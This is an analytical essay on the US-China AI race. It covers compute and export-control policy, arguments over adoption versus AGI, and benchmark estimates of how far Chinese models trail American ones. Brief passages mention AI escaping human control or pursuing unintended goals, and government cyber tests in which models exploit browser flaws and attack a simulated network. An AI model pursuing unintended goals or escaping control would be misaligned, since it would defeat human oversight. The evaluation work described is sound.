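Anthropic published *2028* in May 2026 to persuade American policymakers to protect the country's advantage in compute. *2028* describes one future in which policymakers succeed and another in which they fail.

In the scenario where the United States succeeds, the government has tightened export controls, made it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models, and promoted the use of American AI at home and abroad. In 2028, the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Every company at the frontier is American, and the lead attracts allies, customers and researchers, who help to extend it.

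In the unsuccessful future, the government loosens its controls or leaves the gaps in them open. Chinese companies train on smuggled American chips, rent others in foreign data centres and continue to copy American models. Their models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because its economy and armed forces adopt them faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheaper AI to much of the world. Anthropic's introduction raises the possibility of China overtaking the United States, but that does not happen in the scenario.

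Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, and in the unsuccessful future that gap hardly changes in two years. Anthropic therefore doesn't expect the United States to pull away without new policies. It thinks Chinese companies have stayed close through their own talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

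Anthropic thinks that once the United States had a large lead, its advantage in compute would keep it ahead. A company with more compute can run more experiments, which lead to better methods that get more out of every chip. As AI models do more of the research, the best models also help to build their successors.

A lead compounds only if the leader can keep its methods secret long enough to benefit from them. But AI Futures Project's answer to the objection about Chinese talent partly assumes that methods leak too quickly for either country to get far ahead. Such leaks would make extra Chinese researchers matter less, but also extra American experiments. If methods stay secret, Chinese talent can compound along with American compute. People who use both arguments need to explain why leaks would help China less than they help the United States. Anthropic recognises part of the problem, since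 it wants Congress to clarify that large-scale distillation of this kind is illegal, but methods could still leak in other ways.

Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. It does cite a study's estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At Alexander's rate, that would be a lead of about 12 to 25 months. The match may be a coincidence. The calculation also compares whole countries, so the lead would be much shorter if China pooled its chips and the United States didn't.

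Policy could also shrink the lead. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government let Nvidia sell China the advanced chips then under discussion, the advantage would fall to about two to one. A two-to-one advantage in total compute would be worth only four to seven months at Alexander's rate.

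Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's recommendations would weaken its Chinese competitors and also bring it customers, since it wants the government to promote American AI abroad. However, Chhabra also said that since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted regions, a policy that presumably costs it some sales.

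Other American companies have also benefited from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and won large defence contracts in the same period. The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't make the argument about compute wrong. AI Futures Project makes much the same argument, even though it says it would most like both countries to stop racing.

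### If the decisive advances come in the 2030s

AI Futures Project's argument depends more on timing than on any of its calculations. It expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress enormously. If this doesn't happen until the 2030s, it concedes that "China will be in a strong position". By then China may be making its own advanced chips in large numbers, so chips would no longer be the main constraint and its greater supply of electricity would matter more.

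How long the American lead lasts also depends on how well the United States enforces its controls. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects that under the policies of the time, with mediocre enforcement, a slight American lead in 2027 will shrink almost to nothing by 2030. It thinks China may then make significant amounts of homegrown chips in the early 2030s. With strict enforcement that also covers chipmaking equipment, China might have to wait until the late 2030s, and the United States could keep a strong lead to 2035 and beyond. The group thinks strict enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars.

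AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, uses ASML's history to estimate when China could make its own machines for printing circuits on chips. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The industry took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, to go from starting commercial development of these machines to producing 5-nanometre chips with them on a large scale. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as the start, so at the same pace it would reach that point in 2038 or 2044. Treating China's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 gives 2037 to 2039. The same methods give dates between 2032 and 2038 for older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and can make 7-nanometre chips.

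These dates come from the experience of one company, and China could be faster or slower. Chinese engineers know which designs worked, can take imported machines apart and have help from former ASML employees, but their suppliers are much less experienced than ASML's were. China has already started making DUV machines in small numbers, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. That doesn't contradict the forecast, which is about machines good enough for large-scale 7-nanometre production. China can already make some 7-nanometre chips on imported machines. If Aschenbrenner is right that such chips are good enough, China could become a strong competitor well before its own machines can produce them on a large scale.

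The group's forecasts have shifted enough to change whether the concession applies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted a superhuman AI programmer in 2032, while an earlier model had predicted 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their forecasts earlier in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

An early AGI wouldn't protect the United States from a crisis over Taiwan that cut off TSMC's chips. A reader of *Why America Wins* objected that the scenario leaves out a Chinese invasion. *Situational Awareness* notes that forecasts of AGI and of an invasion had both converged on about 2027. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, but the United States would lose much of the new supply that its growing advantage depends on.

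The AI Futures Project's preferred policy would also give up the advantage of speed. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommended that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group estimates that China would probably be making advanced chips in large numbers by 2040. That gives the Chinese government a reason to like the plan and Americans whose main aim is to beat China a reason to reject it.

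## The case that leading in AGI is the wrong aim

Some people doubt that reaching AGI first is worth a great deal. Those who want more research funding and those who want more chips both assume it is, though they disagree about how to get there first. The skeptics think national advantage comes from adoption, the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy and government. If they are right, even a real American lead in AGI research may matter little, because factories and hospitals gain nothing from models they don't use.

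Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu began the current debate with an opinion piece in the New York Times on 19 August 2025. In a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), they wrote that it was uncertain how soon anyone could achieve AGI. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public and wasting chances to use existing technology. They thought China was much more focused on "using the technology we have now" and that the United States risked falling behind.

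Others soon made similar arguments, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarises in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Jack Shanahan and Kevin Frazier wanted the United States to turn its inventiveness to practical applications. Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the country was "racing toward the wrong finish line".

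In April 2025, before giving this advice, Schmidt described a "San Francisco consensus" that AGI would arrive within three to five years and then extend its own abilities without human input, according to RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026). If that consensus is right, a country that follows the advice and concentrates on today's systems may benefit from them only briefly.

### China's other races

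In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese companies are competing mainly in efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines, while American companies spend enormous sums trying to reach AGI.

Efficiency, or getting more out of limited hardware, helps adoption because more organisations can afford to run a model on their own machines. One technique, quantisation, stores each of a model's parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each but half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the model fits on about a quarter as many chips. Moonshot has trained a model to run at 4 bits from the start. Chan writes that Alibaba's methods can halve memory use without sacrificing performance, but also told Congress that some research finds performance falls at extremely low precision.

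Chan's evidence on adoption is largely about the popularity of Chinese models abroad, which is different from wide use of AI in China. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But when Airbnb saves money with Qwen, an American company becomes more productive, and Alibaba may earn nothing because it gives the model away. China gains influence over the software that other people build on, and perhaps later sales of cloud services. Chan acknowledges that American companies earn far more from their models.

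His case is stronger for physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, although such phones have had trouble accessing WeChat. American companies still lead in self-driving technology and make some of the best robot software, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match Chinese production.

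Chan attributes China's choices partly to government policy and partly to necessity, since Chinese companies lack the chips and capital to compete on compute. That weakens the lesson for the United States, because a country that can't win the race to AGI may sensibly pursue another goal without that goal being the better one. Chan doesn't want the United States to abandon the race either. He supports export controls that preserve its edge in frontier models, and would add public support for open-weight models, electricity supply and university researchers' access to compute. His larger worry is that data centres will crowd out other investment and turn the whole economy into a risky bet on AGI.

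### Who is ahead in adoption

The warning that the United States is falling behind in AI adoption has less support than the advice to adopt more. CSIS compares surveys by McKinsey, by Microsoft, and by SAS and Coleman Parkes, and their results contradict each other.

| Survey | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
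| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI regularly for work | 25% (Greater China) | 15% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million working-age users in China and 58 million in the United States. These totals are the better guide to how much data companies can collect from users, but the share of people using AI better indicates how much it could raise productivity per worker. All three surveys are old for a technology spreading this fast, and none measures how much useful work people get out of it.

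China's advantage in factories is easier to see. It had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. That is more than five times as many, but only about a quarter more per person, because China has about four times the population. The United States is stronger in cloud computing, which makes new software easier to distribute. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, while Chinese businesses have been relatively slow to move to the cloud.

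In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge China dominant in connected devices and critical raw materials, and ahead in energy. They judge a group of countries they call the "G7+" dominant in chips, cloud infrastructure, and digital applications and services. Most office workers would encounter AI through applications, so China has not already won a contest in adoption.

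### Whether being first would bring lasting power

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin disputes the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting and perhaps permanent lead in power. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. He argues that AI development has no finish line, that rivals can copy software quickly, and that models are becoming cheap commodities. He says Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 were within a few per cent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the price. He argues that the advantage goes to whoever uses AI best when everyone can buy nearly the same model.

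In Graylin's historical example, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years in superintelligence would be enough for a decisive military advantage. To answer him, Graylin needs to show both that a lead would end and that nobody could do much with it before then.

Graylin comes closest to proving his case with the armed forces. Approving an AI model for American national security work can take more than 12 months. Graylin cites reports that the planners of the 2026 military operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, but gives no figure. An army using a 20-month-old model gets no benefit from a laboratory's six-month lead.

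Graylin also compares the contest to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and both eat for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter will join in, hunting the stag yields an average of 4*p* weeks of food, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above a quarter. Graylin thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares, such as AI for factories, hospitals and schools. He thinks both countries should concentrate on such practical uses now and pursue superintelligence together later.

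The stag hunt comparison assumes that one country can't build superintelligence by itself, because in the game a lone hunter can never catch the stag, so it can't show that this is true. American companies don't need Chinese help to train a more capable model. They might need it to keep superintelligence from causing a war or a catastrophe, and the stag hunt is a reasonable model of that problem.

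Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, takes the possibility of AGI more seriously and still concludes that it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this could prove unworkable. CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

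- **Economic growth and productive capacity.** Businesses would have to reorganise their work around AGI, and they would gain little from a system that cost more than the workers it replaced.
- **Influence over the global information environment.** People in other countries would have to use the leader's systems, and they might prefer a cheaper rival that was almost as good.
- **New military capabilities.** Armed forces would have to test the systems, train people to use them and change their plans, which is where Graylin finds the longest delays.
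- **Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.** An AI system could pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and the country that built it might suffer first.
- **Downstream political effects.** Job losses or unrest could weaken a country that was otherwise ahead, so CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

The last two mechanisms could leave the first country to reach AGI weaker than before. But CNAS still seems to consider being second harmful, because it recommends that American policymakers rehearse a possible intervention against a Chinese AGI project and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

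### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's main plan for AI adoption is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, issued by the State Council, the country's cabinet. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Smart devices include phones, cars and household gadgets, so people replacing old phones could account for much of the progress. The plan has no target for AGI. The closest it comes is a promise to support "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures.

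The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 went a little further and called for exploring pathways toward AGI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* considers this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and reads the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced scaling is the only route. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that AGI came up briefly at a 2023 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, and finds that the new plan is mainly about putting AI to productive use. The plan also lists, under brain science, a project to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

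The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, that adoption and frontier research are inseparable parts of one strategy. It cites Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI, and Xi did ask for advances in basic theory as well as deployment. But the paper reads too much into some of its evidence. It concedes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI never used the term AGI, and it calls AI Plus's targets "AGI-linked" although they are about devices and agents.

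The evidence from local governments is better. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore new paths toward AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, and Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025. But the newsletter High Capacity observes that Beijing's measures use the Chinese term for AGI almost interchangeably with ordinary "AI" and promise much the same support for compute, data and applications.

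Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing to AGI. They saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for it, and said that most of the influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. Chan describes a Chinese programme resembling the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make chips, which would be useful for AGI whatever Beijing's reasons for wanting them.

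China's companies are more openly ambitious. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. Wu has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These exceptions are significant because the two men's companies make some of China's best models.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the Chinese government's plans with American companies' ambitions. In both countries, companies are building the most capable models, and some of the leading companies in each country say they want AGI. Neither government has publicly committed to a crash programme to build it. The clearest difference is that American companies have much more compute.

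CSET replied to Schmidt and Shanahan that China is pursuing adoption and AGI at the same time. Many of the scientists CSET cites think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, putting robots in Chinese factories could serve both aims. That is still a hypothesis, and most factory robots repeat programmed movements and learn nothing general. But the possibility gives Americans a reason not to conclude from China's interest in adoption that China has given up on AGI.

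### How fast progress could outweigh wide use

In reply to the adoption argument, people who expect fast progress say that if AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability, and wide use of weaker systems wouldn't make up for it. Anthropic expects AI to soon become powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and thinks there is limited time to set the terms of the competition.

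In a simple model, how fast AI improves determines whether a country that is behind can make up for it by using AI for more tasks. Suppose a country's benefit from AI is the value of its systems multiplied by the share of tasks for which it uses them. If the value of the best systems grows by a factor of *G* each year, a country *L* years behind must use AI for *G*^*L* times as many tasks as the leader to get the same benefit. Suppose the lag is six months and the leader uses AI for 40 per cent of tasks. If the value doubles every year, the follower must use AI for 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as many tasks, which is 57 per cent of them. If the value grows tenfold every year, the follower needs 3.2 times as many, or 126 per cent of all tasks, which is impossible.

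These growth rates are invented, and the model treats every task as equally valuable. It also assumes that both countries deploy new systems equally quickly. If the leader takes *D* years longer, the exponent becomes *L* − *D*. A six-month research lead therefore gives no advantage if the leader takes six months longer to deploy, however fast AI improves.

Advocates of adoption therefore have to assume that AI will improve fairly steadily or that rivals will copy advances quickly. They also have to assume that putting AI to use will remain slow and difficult. This assumption could fail, because an AI system able to do any office job could also rewrite a company's software and train its staff, though it couldn't build factories or change the law as easily.

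Advocates of speed have to assume that AI will start improving itself while the United States is ahead, and that American companies can protect their methods long enough to benefit. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if scaling continues to work, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform geopolitics, but he doesn't take this for granted. The government would also need to turn the new ability into power before rivals caught up.

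To benefit from a lead in AGI, the United States would also have to keep control of the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned both that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and that AI could escape human control. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks him why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make energy, manufacturing and alliances irrelevant. Amodei can answer that a lead gives the United States time to be careful, but this is true only if the country uses some of that time to work on safety instead of going faster.

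The two sides could still agree on some policies. For example, faster military testing and approval would help the United States use today's models if progress is slow. If progress is fast, it would keep a short research lead from running out while new models wait for approval.

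## How large the American lead is and which way it is moving

The best Chinese models have usually been about half a year behind the best American models on the market. The lag fell to four or five months in July 2026 and has probably grown since. Published estimates range from almost nothing to most of a year, partly because the lag changes from month to month but mostly because evaluators use different tests and definitions.

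DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about two months behind the American frontier by DeepSeek's own results. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimated 2.2 months, using the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. But CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model and put it about eight months behind.

### Capability lag and catch-up time

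Capability lag is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the follower will need to match what the leader can do now, so it is a forecast. The two can differ a lot. Suppose American models score 50 on a test in January and 60 in June, and a Chinese model scores 50 in July. The capability lag is six months, but if Chinese models improve by one point a month, the catch-up time is ten months.

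*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains why it is hard to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Counting from the earlier, weaker American model overstates the lag, and counting from the later, stronger one understates it. An evaluator can instead fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, but that hides sudden jumps.

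### How CAISI turns test results into months

CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which comes from exam design. A raw exam mark depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and item response theory estimates the two separately. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions.

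Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds.

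GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that V4 solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so the two models will look nearly equal in an evaluation made up mostly of easy tasks.

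CAISI's own results follow this pattern. V4 scored 96 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI compared V4 with older American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

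The result depends somewhat on CAISI's choice of weights. Each of the five fields counts equally, but cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so those two tests make up 40 per cent of the total. V4 did badly on both, scoring 32 per cent against 71 in cybersecurity and 46 against 79 in abstract reasoning. CAISI also estimated V4's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. Other weights could have given a shorter lag. However, Epoch AI, a research group that uses a much broader set of benchmarks, also places V4 slightly below GPT-5.

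### Why a gap of 2.7 per cent means little

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 per cent.

The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's best model a rating of 1,503. If that was 2.7 per cent higher than the best Chinese model's rating, the Chinese model had 1,503 divided by 1.027, or about 1,464. (The same report lists Alibaba, the leading Chinese company, at 1,449. That would make the gap 3.7 per cent, so the two figures probably come from different dates or different models.)

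In such a system, if two models' ratings differ by *d* points, voters prefer the higher-rated model with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The American model's 39-point lead means that people preferred its answer 56 per cent of the time, which is a small but real advantage.

This difference is meaningless as a percentage of the lower rating, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the gap would grow from 2.7 to 8.4 per cent, even though no votes had changed.

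Arena also measures only part of a model's ability, because voters judge answers to the questions they happen to ask. Two models can satisfy voters almost equally well even if one is much better at a programming task that takes hours.

Percentages make more sense for tests scored from 0 to 100, but the size of the gap still depends on how hard the questions are. In CAISI's results, V4 was 6 per cent behind GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions and 44 per cent behind on PortBench.

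### The record since 2023, and DeepSeek R1

The longest consistent series comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item response theory. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures don't support some of the more dramatic accounts of China's progress. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. DW describes the gap shrinking from as much as five years to a few months. Epoch AI's series has no lag longer than 14 months.

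Epoch AI has also published scores for individual models, using data from 1 September 2026, which can be used to calculate more recent lags. The table gives two figures for each lag, one counted from the American record-setter that scored just above the Chinese model and one from the record-setter that scored just below it.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best American score at the time | Capability lag in months |
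|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 161.7 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 161.7 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

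DeepSeek R1 came closest to matching the leading American model. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and in December it released a stronger one, o1. DeepSeek released R1 five weeks later, on 20 January 2025, and it scored only three points lower than o1. Investors reacted by selling American technology stocks, which lost $1 trillion in value (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

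The near tie ended in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and raised the record to 147.1. DeepSeek's improved version of R1, released at the end of May, scored 142.0, still just short of o1, which was by then more than five months old. By November the lag was about seven months.

The table also explains part of the disagreement about spring 2026. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's measure. The scores are close enough that either model could have been the better one. China's lag that April was five or six months if Kimi K2.6 was its best model and eight or more if V4 was.

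The best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, and by eight points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, open-weight models would need about seven months to gain eight points. This catch-up time is longer than the lag because the leading closed models had recently improved faster than the long-run trend.

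### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had jolted Silicon Valley. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of building web pages, and Moonshot promised to release the model's parameters within two weeks.

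Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, with a score of 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, scored 56 and cost nearly twice as much per task.

Kimi K3 looked even better in Moonshot's own results, where it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 published benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model that was seven months old.

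A week after the announcement, the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. That was better than GLM-5.2's 24 per cent but well below the leading American models. The most capable models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running their own code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

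The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded six and seven times.

These results cover only one field and come from few tests. The institutes also switched off the American companies' external safeguards, which made the models more capable at hacking than the versions customers could use. This is the right way to compare what each country can build, but it overstates the difference in what a paying customer could do, because Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

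The UK AI Security Institute also compares open-weight and closed models on 70 shorter cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the institute's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. So Chinese models can be far behind the best American models in hacking even while the lag, measured in months, is shrinking.

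For overall ability, scaling01's essay put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex of February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro of March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The essay used a preliminary score of 155.5, which Epoch AI later raised to 157.3, but the new score is still between those of the same two models. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a wider range of lags, from about eight months down to about three.

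Artificial Analysis's index put Kimi K3's lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Estimates differ in the same way for the two Chinese models that caused the most discussion before it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

| Source of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | about 2 months | up to 2 months (coding only) | under 2 months |
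| Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| CAISI | about 8 months | about 6 months | no overall estimate |
| Epoch AI's scores | 8.5 to 10.4 months | 6.9 to 8.3 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

In scaling01's view, the July 2026 index measured everyday usefulness better than general ability. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of it, and companies can improve their models at both by training directly on similar tasks. CAISI and Epoch AI include harder material and account for each test's difficulty.

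The essay also forecast when Chinese models would catch up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to a limited group of organisations in April and which would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. If recent trends held, Moonshot would reach that score around 23 December 2026, Z.ai a week later, and Chinese models as a whole by March 2027. By scaling01's count, these dates are 8.6, 8.8 and 11 months after the release of Mythos Preview. They are between five and eight months after the release of Kimi K3.

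Kimi K3 didn't stay near the top for long. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index on 4 September, adding tasks such as answering professional questions from long PDF documents, and changed it again later that month. In the company's announcement, reproduced by The Code, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 44, behind at least six American models. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.

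Between July and September, Kimi K3 went from three points behind the leading model to nine, but newer American models accounted for only half of that six-point increase. The other half came from a wider gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, the leader in July, which scored 50 on the September tests. That gap grew from three points to six, although neither model was new.

### From a record low to a widening gap

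The gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be closing in October 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a July estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which produces research for investors, that Chinese models were a record-low 6 per cent behind, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By 9 October, China Daily was reporting a new low of about 3 per cent, which Bloomberg Intelligence linked to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September.

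Two months later V4.1 Flash wasn't among the top 20 models in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. Even OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 57.

Huxiu compares this with January 2026, when the best Chinese model was only four points behind. That comparison exaggerates the change, because Artificial Analysis introduced a much harder version of its index on 27 October. The new version gives more weight to programming and scientific research, and complex tasks that a model must carry out by itself make up 55 per cent of the total. In a test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent.

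The change since 27 October is better evidence because the tests stayed the same. The best American score rose from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 in six weeks.

Six weeks is a short time, and the gap always widens when an American company releases a model and narrows when a Chinese company does. Kimi K3 came out at a good time, about five weeks after Claude Fable 5 and eight days before Claude Opus 5, while V4 came out the day after GPT-5.5. But bad timing doesn't explain December's figures very well, because the ranking included Chinese models that had just come out. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 2 December, and MiniMax released M4 the next day.

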